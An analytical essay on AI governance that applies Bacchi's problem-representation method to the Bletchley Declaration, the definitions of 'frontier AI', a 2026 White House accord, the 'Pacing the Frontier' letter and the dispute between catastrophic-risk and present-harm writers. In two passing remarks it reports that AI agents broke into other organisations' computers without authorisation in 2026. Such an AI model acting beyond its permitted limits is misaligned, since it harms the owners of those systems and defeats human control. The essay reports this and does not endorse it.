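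The accord sets no threshold for deaths, damage or compute, and it applies only to its signers. But Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments can over time shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that never signed. A court might one day ask why a developer had no outside auditor when its competitors did. The signers also said "it may make sense" to turn the accord's steps into law later.

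The administration has since added dates. Officials met the companies on 3 December, and the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. The dates are still an advance on California, where legislators dropped a compulsory audit that would have started in 2030.

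The government has also taken on a role that the accord didn't give it. In October Trump created an interagency body, the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Force had told AI laboratories to report incidents. If officials need these reports, the problem is now both what companies fail to notice and what they notice but keep to themselves, which is close to California's diagnosis.

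### A problem of speed

A company could carry out every promise in the accord and still build more powerful models as fast as it liked. "Pacing the Frontier" is about that speed. More than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed it on 28 July 2026, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) and that nobody can easily predict how much this would accelerate progress. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (reprinted in Willison).

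The proposal implies that nobody has a way to slow AI development, which is a slightly different problem from AI moving too fast. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signers don't call for a stop or a pause. They want "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month halt, which implied that development was already too fast and that the laboratories had to change. The 2026 signers work at the laboratories and ask the government to act, and their request doesn't require their employers to slow down in the meantime.

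The explanation for this is competition, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes using a standard example from game theory. Suppose two laboratories score each outcome from 1 to 4. Racing while the other slows down scores 4, both slowing down scores 3 each, both racing scores 2 each, and slowing down alone scores 1. Each laboratory scores higher by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3. If a government imposes a two-point penalty on racing, the scores for racing fall to 2 and 0, and each laboratory does better by slowing down. On this account, the laboratories are trapped rather than reckless, and only an outsider can change their situation.

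The argument presupposes that the laboratories prefer slowing down together to racing together. A company that expects to win the race, or that thinks safety depends on its being first, may assign 3 to both companies racing and 2 to both slowing down. Such a company races because it prefers to, not because it is trapped, and it would resist or evade an agreement to slow down. According to thezvi, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which is some evidence that they prefer slowing down together. The evidence isn't strong, since a company gives up little by endorsing a way to slow down before one exists.

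Amodei's essay of September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier", raises both problems, self-control and speed. According to the news agency ANI, he set out three steps: outside evaluators working within the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. This is the step a company can take alone, and it addresses the same problem of self-control as the accord. The other two steps address speed and require competitors and other governments to act as well. The essay and the accord came seventeen days apart, and only outside evaluation has a counterpart among the accord's four layers.

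The call for pacing has made less progress than the accord. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from late November, Trump opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, while Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, calls for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. International talks have continued on other subjects. In September, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that it was still not working in mid-November. After the two presidents met that month, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, although no written statement from the talks included this. The notification system implies that the problem is an accident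 that one government mistakes for an attack. It would let Washington warn Beijing that something had gone wrong, without slowing AI development.

The table sets the readings side by side.

| Text | Proposal | Implied problem | Who must act | Main presupposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Presume systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, with extra duties of testing and reporting | Very capable models, whatever anyone uses them for | Developers of the largest models, under the Commission | Dangerous abilities appear first in the models that took the most computation |
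| California's SB 53 | Publish safety frameworks and model reports; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | The state and the public know too little about what could cause a single mass-harm event | About five to eight large developers, with lighter duties for smaller ones | Developers can foresee the danger, and publicity makes them careful |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee | Companies lack control over their own models | The companies that signed | A company with the right reporting lines will find and fix faults |
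| "Pacing the Frontier" | An international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development | Nobody is able to slow down alone | The US government, then other governments | Laboratories would rather slow down together than race |
| Amodei's essay | Outside evaluators, industry coordination, global cooperation | Weak outside scrutiny, and speed | Each developer for the evaluators; competitors and governments for the rest | Scrutiny can start with one company, but pacing cannot |

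## How "frontier AI" became an object of policy

In 2025 California's legislators defined a "frontier developer" in law, and a year later the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" used "frontier" in their title without explaining it. According to *Frontier Panic*, a 2026 Palladium essay, people used "frontier model" for some time to mean any cutting-edge system before it became a formal category around 2023. Bacchi's third question is how such a category came about and where events might have gone differently. Most of the evidence here is in dated public documents, so an analyst relies less on participants' memories than Bacchi did with "alcohol problems".

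### The paper that defined the term

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed rules for "what we term 'frontier AI' models", meaning highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to threaten public safety. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Anderljung and colleagues wrote "could" because, as far as they knew, no model on the market had such capabilities yet, but they thought regulators should assume that the next generation might.

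They had three reasons for regulating developers as well as users:

- Abilities can appear without warning. As developers built larger language models, some went quite suddenly from failing at modular arithmetic to doing it well.
- Safeguards fail, because users keep finding prompts that get around them.
- Models spread. Meta gave approved researchers access to its language model LLaMA in February 2023, and within a week people had posted it on public websites. In March, Stanford researchers adapted it in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT, for less than $600.

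Regulators can enforce rules on AI users they can find, such as hospitals or police forces. But such rules will miss some of the most dangerous cases if nobody knows what a model can do or who will have a copy next month, so Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulators have to step in while the developer is still building the model. This argument made the model itself an object of policy, whereas the European Commission's 2021 proposal had sorted AI systems by use.

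The claim about sudden abilities is the most doubtful of the three, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that researchers dispute it. If abilities improve smoothly, regulators can forecast them and have less need to prepare for surprises. The argument about copying would still hold, because a model can be stolen even if its abilities were predicted.

Eight of the 24 authors, including three of the six lead authors, listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab. Others came from universities, a law firm and research institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. According to a note on the first page, authors do not necessarily endorse every claim, and their authorship does not imply their employers' endorsement. Scott (2026), a critic of the AI companies, calls frontier AI "the industry's term". That is about half right for the policy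 category, which company employees defined together with outside researchers.

### From dangerous to most advanced

Later in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, adopting the word "frontier" to describe themselves. That October, ahead of its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British government published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. For the summit, the government defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do many tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" (quoted in Ditchley 2024).

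No published WPR study seems to have compared the two definitions, so this comparison is a new application of Bacchi's question. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI by the danger a model might pose. The British government defined it by how a model compares with the best ones available, without mentioning danger. Suppose that one of the best models of 2023 could give a beginner useful help with making a nerve agent, and that by 2026 it is far behind the leaders. It would still be a frontier model under Anderljung and colleagues' definition, but not under the British one as read in 2026, even though its answers about nerve agents have not changed. Conversely, the newest model counts as frontier AI under the British definition even if every test finds it harmless.

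Defining frontier AI by rank is practical because officials can identify the most advanced models far more easily than the dangerous ones. But it assumes that more advanced models are more dangerous, and it keeps attention on the latest releases from a handful of companies.

At the summit the governments changed the definition again. They kept the comparison with today's best models but added "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm. Anderljung and colleagues had left out narrow models, such as software built to find toxic compounds, because they thought more targeted rules would suit them better. A specialised tool of that sort could therefore count as frontier AI in November but not in July.

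### What the governments promised at Bletchley

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The word "extinction" does not appear in it, which may surprise people who remember the summit for its talk of doom. The governments begin with AI's benefits, then list areas where people already encounter it, such as housing, employment, education and justice, and recognise "significant risks" there too. In a single sentence, they say that human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation, privacy and several other matters need attention. They call these issues "critically important" and say that addressing them is urgent.

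The following paragraph is about the frontier, where the governments see "particular safety risks". They name deliberate misuse and loss of control, are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mention disinformation. They see potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and call understanding these risks "especially urgent", whereas they call dealing with bias urgent.

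The word "resolve" occurs four times:

- The governments resolve to cooperate on "the broad range of risks posed by AI", through existing international forums and other initiatives. Bias and privacy fall under this promise.
- On the risks of frontier AI, they resolve to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation and bring in more countries.
- They resolve to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety.
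- They resolve to keep up a global dialogue on AI and to continue research on frontier AI safety.

The detailed agenda also covers only frontier AI. Its two parts are a shared scientific understanding of the risks and national policies that respond to them, including evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing. So although the concerns include a worker rejected for a job by biased software, the agenda contains nothing specific for her.

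The summit's limited purpose is an innocent and reasonably good explanation for the mismatch between concerns and resolutions. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) states that Britain convened the meeting "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", and the governments welcomed work that other bodies were already doing on AI's everyday effects. But the most important decision was the choice of subject, which the British government made a few months before the delegates arrived. The historical question is why it chose frontier AI.

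The promises on frontier AI are also weak. The governments say that developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and "encourage" them to be transparent about their plans. They set no limits or deadlines, and the only date they mention is 2024, when they hope to meet again. Nearly everything they commit to is research and discussion. By Bacchi's first question, the implied problem is that governments don't yet understand these models well enough, and scientists have the most new work to do. California's legislators described the problem in a similar way two years later.

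### How the government staged the summit

*AI policymaking as drama*, by Powell and McKelvey, describes AI policy as theatre. It appeared in the 2024 special issue *(Un)Stable Diffusions*, edited by McKelvey, Redden and colleagues. Powell and McKelvey explicitly set aside Bacchi's kind of analysis and study the stage on which people discuss a problem, who gets a part and who has to watch.

In Powell and McKelvey's account, AI discussions in Britain in the mid-2010s focused on ethics, and companies issued principles and set up ethics boards. Both had taken part in discussions before the summit. One of them worked on JUST AI, a project at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London that supported artists and researchers working on racial justice and AI at borders, and that also addressed AI's environmental impact. The project sometimes felt out of step with the policy work around it. By 2023, they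 write, attention had moved to risk and safety, partly because of ChatGPT and partly because well-funded researchers were warning of threats to all of humanity. They describe the summit as an invitation-only meeting of many industry representatives, a few senior politicians and some academics, though "not your authors". The government invited very few civil society groups. Discussions of work, access rights and public accountability took place at separate events, the AI Fringe.

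Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (2025) supports part of this. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak advertised the summit by naming OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and promising a conversation with Elon Musk exclusively on Musk's platform, X.

*AI policymaking as drama* relies mostly on its authors' own experience. It gives no count of who attended and no comparison with other summits, where invitation lists are also normal. It also says that the governments called for AI safety institutes in the Bletchley Declaration, but the text contains no such call. The United States did announce an institute at the summit, separately from the declaration, as Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023) reports.

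The article's best-documented case is Canadian. The minister responsible for Canada's AI bill told a parliamentary committee that more than 300 meetings or consultations had informed the process. When the technology critic Andrew Clement obtained the list, it showed that most of the meetings were with industry and that most took place after the government had published the bill. One of the article's two authors was on the list for such a meeting. A researcher would need similar lists to make the same argument about Bletchley. The article shows convincingly that British policy had other subjects available a few years earlier, but it doesn't show that the staging of the summit pushed them out.

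### Large claims and small commitments

In late 2023, the officials behind the summit and the G7's Hiroshima Process, a parallel effort by seven rich democracies, described frontier AI as a turning point for humanity that could bring enormous public benefit or irreparable harm. They then produced voluntary commitments, non-binding codes of conduct and national safety institutes with limited powers. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues call these results "vastly out of sync" with the problem the officials had described.

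The wording of the Bletchley Declaration supports the criticism that governments' actions fell short of their warnings. Someone who believes the warnings can conclude that governments did far too little, while someone who doubts them can conclude that officials were exaggerating. Leslie and colleagues object to the "inflationary rhetoric" and ask who controls the technology, who decides how companies deploy it and who benefits. They would treat AI as a global public utility under democratic control. This proposal also implies a diagnosis, that the problem is private ownership. The gap between words and actions neither supports nor undermines that diagnosis, because governments could impose very strict duties on private laboratories without changing who owns them.

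A mild first agreement is also what one would expect from a meeting that included both the United States and China, so it is fairer to judge by what came after. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks for identifying and handling severe risks. In September 2025 California turned a similar promise into law for large developers, with modest fines, and New York followed with its RAISE Act. The gap has therefore narrowed somewhat, though only in a few places and mostly through duties to disclose.

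### Whether the focus was justified

Several observers thought the British government had picked the right subject for its AI summit because the models were new. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) says the summit was held because the capabilities of general-purpose models had called existing views of the risks into question. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the government with defining the summit's scope precisely and calls the summit "a substantive contribution" to global AI governance. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, from the Blavatnik School of Government, concludes that, "for all the carping", the summit moved the world forward on AI safety.

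AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* states the opposite view. The organisation, which investigates the effects of automated systems, accepts that considering novel risks is not wrong in itself. But it objects to the summit's focus on hypothetical and even "science-fiction-style" dangers, because whoever gets attention also gets power.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. One is whether large language models raised safety issues that existing rules did not cover. Anderljung and colleagues' arguments about copying and unpredictable users are good reasons to think they did, and since the break-ins that AI developers disclosed in 2026, "science fiction" is a poor description of models acting outside their permitted limits. The other question is whether those issues deserved the summit to themselves. A government can have good reasons to study a new danger and still be wrong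 to give it the only international meeting of the year. Neither side offered a way to compare the value of that meeting with one on, say, automated hiring.

Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, comes closest to explaining why Britain acted when it did. She finds that the UK changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis that followed the release of well-known generative models, and to a framing of AI as a threat to humanity. This fits Foucault's account, in which a problematization begins with a real difficulty that prompts people to respond but does not determine their response. It also means that the focus could be reversed, and Opinio Juris reports that British policy has since taken "a sharp turn".

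### Other names for the same models

The best evidence that the models did not determine the category is that governments gave much the same models different names at almost the same time. Forrest's *The Knowns and Unknowns of Crossing the AI Frontier* points out that President Biden issued an executive order on 30 October 2023 that called them "dual-use" foundation models. Two days later, governments at the Bletchley summit used the term "frontier AI". That December, negotiators in Brussels agreed on rules for "general-purpose AI models", with further duties for those that carry "systemic risk".

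According to a footnote, Anderljung and colleagues knew of the European term but avoided it so that readers would not confuse their narrower class with the one in EU law. This ordinary reason shows the risk of reading deep purposes into every choice of word.

The names still matter because each covers a different set of models and gives officials a different basis for acting on them. The last column of the table is an interpretation based on the definitions and the ordinary meaning of the words.

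| Term | What puts a model in the category | What officials can most easily govern |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Training on broad data, and use for many tasks | The relation between a developer and everyone who builds on its model, including small and old models |
| Dual-use foundation model | Civilian usefulness together with a danger to security | Access and transfer, as with goods that have civilian and military uses |
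| General-purpose AI | Ability to do many different tasks | Routine duties for all such developers, such as documentation and copyright policies |
| Systemic risk | High-impact capabilities whose effects could spread through society | A model's effects across a whole market, with extra testing and reporting |
| Frontier AI | Possible danger (Anderljung and colleagues), or rank among today's models (the British government) | The next model from a few leading developers, before its release |

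The term "frontier" made it natural for the Bletchley summit to discuss the abilities of models that had not been released yet. If governments had settled on "foundation model" instead, the summit would have had more reason to discuss copyright and the many small firms that build on other companies' models. That term also covers older models that were not a concern at Bletchley. A definition that Anderljung and colleagues quote gives BERT, a language model from 2018, as an example.

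Adopting a term does not commit a government to one view of AI. The European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration and then legislated in its own vocabulary, and its category of systemic risk covers many of the models that Californians call frontier models. *What Are Frontier AI Models*, an explainer from the American think tank Third Way, describes the EU's documentation duties as rules for "frontier AI developers", although the EU chose another term and those duties reach well beyond the leading companies. Applying the term to laws that don't use it makes the category look natural.

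### Origins and motives

On the second day of the summit, Benjamin (2023) asked whether it was about building trust or "simply a lot of posturing" that would entrench monopolies. Many critics have since given the second answer. The documents show that company employees helped define frontier AI, that the companies named a forum after it, and that the British government gave their chief executives prominent places at Bletchley, but they don't show why.

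In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and suggested that governments might license frontier models. The proposal can be read as self-interested, since licences protect large companies from smaller rivals that can't afford the process. But a licensing authority could also refuse a licence to OpenAI, whose employees helped write the paper. The text fits self-interest and sincere concern about safety equally well. To choose between them, a historian would need lobbying records, internal messages or the testimony of people who were there. Even proof of a selfish motive would not settle whether the models are dangerous.

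Scott offers critics a better argument, because it doesn't depend on evidence about motives. He compares "Pacing the Frontier" with another open letter, which favours openly available models, and thinks both support the same arrangement, with AI entrenched throughout society and its most powerful systems in few hands. "Their connection requires no secret agreement", he writes, because both letters share the same assumptions. He also claims that government management of frontier AI could make the leading companies indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules. This claim can be checked against existing laws. In California, for example, developers set the thresholds at which their own models count as dangerous.

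## Catastrophic risk and present harm as two accounts of the problem

The argument over whether the Bletchley summit had the right subject continued a dispute from earlier in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a halt in training the largest models. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models, in a footnote, and the researchers behind that paper publicly criticized the letter within days. In May, another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. People who write about AI have since tended to sort one another into two camps, one worried about catastrophe and the other about present harm.

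People who focus on catastrophic risk and people who focus on present harm each accuse the other side of ignoring what matters most, so their dispute is a good test of Bacchi's fourth question, which asks about the silences in a problem representation. No published WPR study seems to have applied that question to both sides, and the comparison here is the author's own.

### Four texts

The pause letter described laboratories in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their creators, can reliably control. It called on the laboratories to stop for six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The laboratories would use the pause to write shared safety rules with outside experts. The letter also called for a dedicated regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, and liability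 for harm.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) contains a 22-word statement whose signers wanted "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't name who creates the risk or who should reduce it. The comparison with pandemics makes this omission easy to miss, because pandemics aren't usually manufactured. The signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three companies that could plausibly build an AI that causes extinction.

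The "Stochastic Parrots" researchers replied to the pause letter through the Distributed AI Research Institute. Their statement (DAIR, 2023) listed three harms that were already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking data without permission, synthetic media were spreading, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. It argued that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders", and called for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model architectures and making them accountable for their products' outputs. It also argued that the people most affected, such as migrants at automated borders, artists and gig workers, should have a say.

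The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, has set out the longest version of this view in *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025). The report describes AI as "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". On this account, making a chatbot perfectly accurate would not solve the problem. The report calls instead for labour campaigns, antitrust enforcement, firm bans on the most harmful uses, and an end to companies assessing themselves.

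| | Center for AI Safety statement | Future of Life Institute letter | DAIR reply | Brennan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Make extinction risk a global priority | Pause training above GPT-4 for six months | Compulsory transparency and liability for builders | Organize workers, restrict uses, break up corporate power |
| Implied problem | The world takes a deadly danger too lightly | A race that no laboratory can control | Companies exploit people and escape blame | A few firms decide how everyone else lives |
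| Who causes it | AI; no person named | Competing laboratories | People and companies that build and deploy AI | Large technology firms, with government help |
| Who suffers | Everyone | Society and humanity | Named groups of workers, migrants, women and artists | The public, and marginalized people most |
| When | At some future time | Soon, unless laboratories stop now | Now | Now, and for the past decade |
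| Who must act | Not stated | Laboratories, then governments | Regulators, with a say for those affected | Workers, campaigners and legislators |

### What the catastrophic-risk texts leave out

Critics of these texts usually say that they ignore labour, surveillance and the distribution of gains and losses, and the extinction statement does omit all three. The press release around it is a little broader. It says that addressing the damage AI already does is "crucial", and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, mentions malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks. He doesn't mention wages, biased software or surveillance. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble, which explained the narrow focus by saying that people find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks.

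The charge fits the pause letter less well. DAIR claimed that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms", but in the same reply DAIR welcomed its proposal for watermarks, which deals with synthetic media. DAIR also agreed with the signers that "unelected tech leaders" should not make decisions of this kind. So the letter at least touches on two of the three harms.

The letter omits surveillance and discrimination, and it takes a narrow view of labour. The signers ask whether we should automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". They have in mind workers whom machines may replace later. They don't mention people who already work for AI companies, such as those who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering what the models produce.

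That omission affects the proposal itself. The signers want developers to make existing systems safer and better "aligned", which developers often do by paying people to rate or filter a model's answers. Six months of safety work could therefore mean more of the labour that DAIR objects to.

The letter also does not address who would gain from the pause. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that the proposal did not cover systems already on the market. OpenAI could have gone on selling GPT-4 for six months, and its rivals could at most have caught up with it. The pause's supporters should have counted both points as drawbacks, though neither shows that the pause was a bad idea.

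Some people who study catastrophic risk have made the complaint about distribution themselves. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that a small, wealthy and unrepresentative group dominates research on existential risk, and that the field's advice could do humanity more harm than good. They want researchers to separate the study of extinction from any one theory of what makes the future valuable, and to let a much wider public judge which risks are worth taking. It is therefore inaccurate to say that everyone in "the catastrophic-risk camp" ignores power.

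### What the present-harm texts leave out

The matching charge is that present-harm texts ignore unlikely but enormous losses, future people, and loss of control over AI. The first part doesn't fit the AI Now Institute's work, which does discuss rare, large losses. Brennan and colleagues warn that if banks, hospitals and schools all depend on one cloud provider, a single failure could stop them all at once. *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns that governments will weaken nuclear regulation to power data centres and expose the public to more radiation. A related page from the institute, *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry*, uses the phrase "catastrophic risks". In these cases, though, the reactor or the cloud provider fails, and the AI system does not act on its own initiative.

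There is little about future generations in any of the four texts. This omission matters if one thinks that people who might exist later count as much as people alive now. If only the eight billion people alive today are counted, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means an expected loss of eight lives. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10^16 people could still live on Earth, and counting them raises the expected loss to ten million. People who agree on the probability of extinction can therefore differ about a millionfold on its importance, depending on whether they count future people.

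DAIR rejects the second calculation as part of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism", the view that the far future should dominate our decisions. But people can worry about extinction without being longtermists, since a one in a thousand chance of it means an expected loss of eight million people now alive. Objecting to longtermism therefore answers the argument from tiny probabilities but not the argument from moderate ones. That argument depends on how likely extinction is, and Cremer and Kemp doubt that expected values are a sound guide when nobody knows the probability.

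The present-harm writers hold strong views on loss of control. DAIR calls "powerful digital minds" imaginary. The preprint *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the existential-risk thesis as an "ideological distraction" from concentrated computing power and from surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from data about people's behaviour. It classes the thesis as a "speculative hypothesis", not a demonstrated probability. Most unprecedented disasters could fairly be described that way before they happen, so this classification can't settle how much precaution is reasonable.

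As evidence, Brennan and colleagues cite a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce artificial general intelligence, a machine as broadly capable as a person. The survey dates from 2025 at the latest, and it doesn't measure the risk of losing control of AI systems. A system can be unreliable and far from general intelligence and still do things its operators have forbidden. In 2026 AI agents broke into other organizations' computers without authorization, so people now have to discuss loss of control as a present problem as well as a future one.

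In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) had already objected to the labels "near term" and "long term", pointing out that bias will persist for a long time and that failures of control might do serious damage within a decade, "if not already".

The proposals in the present-harm texts also have an unexamined drawback. If a powerful model could help someone do serious harm, publishing its architecture and training data might make it easier to build another. This is a reason to let inspectors see some details that the public doesn't. DAIR doesn't discuss this possibility, presumably because it doesn't believe in the danger.

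### When an omission is a finding

An analyst can fault either camp by listing what its documents leave out, but some gaps, such as the absence of hiring software from SB 53, exist only because different documents cover different problems. Four questions help distinguish these gaps from real findings.

- Did the writers claim to cover the whole subject?
- Would they have to change their proposal, or defend it differently, if they took the missing matter into account?
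- Have the same people dealt with it elsewhere, and proposed something of similar weight?
- Did they leave it out, or did they consider it and reject it?

The question about scope is a stronger criticism of the AI Now Institute than of the Center for AI Safety. In a long report, Brennan and colleagues asked readers to look at the AI ecosystem "as a whole", so leaving out a danger is a real gap. The Center's statement is only 22 words long and doesn't claim to cover the whole field. Its brevity is not a full excuse, though, because calling something a global priority means ranking it above other things. The signers put extinction from AI next to pandemics and nuclear war, and that ranking needs a defence however short the statement is. Whether such rankings draw attention away from other harms is an empirical question.

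The most useful question is whether addressing an omitted issue would have changed the proposal, because the analyst must then show that the omission matters. Adding facial recognition to the pause letter would not have altered the case for a pause. Adding the workers who filter models' output would have forced the signers to say how they wanted laboratories to carry out the safety research. Similarly, addressing dangerous copies would have forced DAIR to say more about its disclosure rules. By this test, each side has at least one significant silence, but several of the usual accusations fail.

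A letter may omit a problem that the organization behind it addresses in other documents. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the group Encode Justice published a joint letter on "both present harms and emerging threats", with three policy proposals for the United States. The institute's website also carries a declaration from March 2026 against replacing people in ever more roles and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. The pause letter is therefore poor evidence of what the institute cares about in 2026. The press release for the extinction statement is much weaker evidence of its signers' attention to present harms than these documents are of the institute's, because it expresses concern about those harms but proposes no action.

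"Silence" is the wrong word for a danger that the writers considered and rejected. DAIR thinks the danger is fictional, which is a factual claim that should be checked. Recording it as a blind spot would be unfair to DAIR and would leave the claim untested.

Division of labour has its own weakness, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They distinguish four ways AI ethics and AI safety deal with each other: open confrontation, refusal to engage, coexistence in separate compartments, and "critical bridging", which means mapping disagreements while working on shared problems. When the fields work in separate compartments, one group handles fairness, the other handles alignment, and nobody asks how the two interact, so they neglect topics that concern both. The workers who filter output are one example. In the papers that Gyevnár and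 Kasirzadeh surveyed, safety researchers study human feedback as a training method, while ethics researchers study the abuse of crowdworkers.

Silences in a text can count as findings, but they are poor evidence of motive. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers, said the pause letter asserted priorities that benefit the Future of Life Institute's supporters. The suspicion was reasonable because the Musk Foundation was a major donor, but the letter's omissions don't confirm it. Interviews with signatories are better evidence, though still limited. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), written for a course at MIT, reports interviews with a sample of early signatories about why they had signed. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and the interviewees approved how it represented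 them, so it records the reasons they were willing to give.

### "Existential for her"

Kamala Harris, then US vice president, disputed the use of the word "existential" at the time of the Bletchley summit. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) quotes her describing a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, then asking, "is that not existential for her?" Wang takes her to be asking whose safety the summit was about.

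Harris was not the first to stretch the word "existential," though someone could object that she was playing on two meanings of it, because a threat to one woman's life is not a threat to humanity. Cremer and Kemp trace the technical meaning to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined an existential risk as one that threatens either extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They point out that, under this definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology. The technical meaning was therefore already odd, since it can cover a long and peaceful future in which nobody dies early.

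Her question also changes how one compares harms. Extinction ranks far ahead of every other harm if we count deaths, but the woman in her example has a much stronger claim if we ask how completely a harm destroys the life of the person who suffers it. The number of victims then becomes only one consideration. Bristow and colleagues find a similar difference between the two research communities. Researchers concerned with future AI mostly add up benefits and losses across everybody, including later generations, while those concerned with present harm give priority to people who are already badly off.

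Wang shows how this affects law. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination as a safety matter, while California's SB 1047 focused on mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could meet either standard without meeting the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a term loose enough that groups can cooperate around it while meaning different things by it.

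### One problematization or two?

Plutarch and Galen disagreed about advisers, but both worried that a flatterer could pass for an honest friend. Those who focus on catastrophic risk and those who focus on present harm may likewise be giving rival answers to the same question of how to assess and limit the risks of AI. A rough test of this is whether both camps would accept the same evidence.

The two camps have much in common. Bristow and colleagues note that both distrust the companies, blame competitive pressure, and support many of the same policies. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) trace "risk thresholds", the levels of danger that a society will tolerate, to Cold War analyses of nuclear systems, and they want democratic deliberation about acceptable levels of harm from AI. The AI Now Institute presents their work as a warning that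 speculation about existential risk is helping to justify the hurried use of military AI. A signer of the extinction statement might dispute that and still accept their whole method. Khlaaf's objection is that the other side assesses risk badly. In November 2026, according to a summary on the AI Now Institute's website, she contrasted real safety concerns with "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and recommended the established field of risk assessment.

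Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have the most systematic evidence. They collected the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers up to July 2025, and one of them assigned each paper up to three categories of risk or remedy. Seven areas of risk appeared in both fields, including poor benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. By a computer measure, the two sets of papers grew more similar over the years, mostly because safety papers became more like the average ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that some of the recent convergence may come from researchers writing with the same AI tools.

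The survey can't settle the question, however, because it sorted both fields' papers by type of risk. It classified a paper about racial injustice as a paper about the risk of discrimination, whether or not its writers saw injustice as a risk. The counts of distinctive words, which don't depend on those categories, point to a difference. "Injustice" and "recourse" appear almost entirely in the ethics papers, and talk of catastrophe almost entirely in the safety papers. The two fields can also share an interest for different reasons. Ethics researchers want explanations of AI decisions so that someone can be held to account after a failure, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure.

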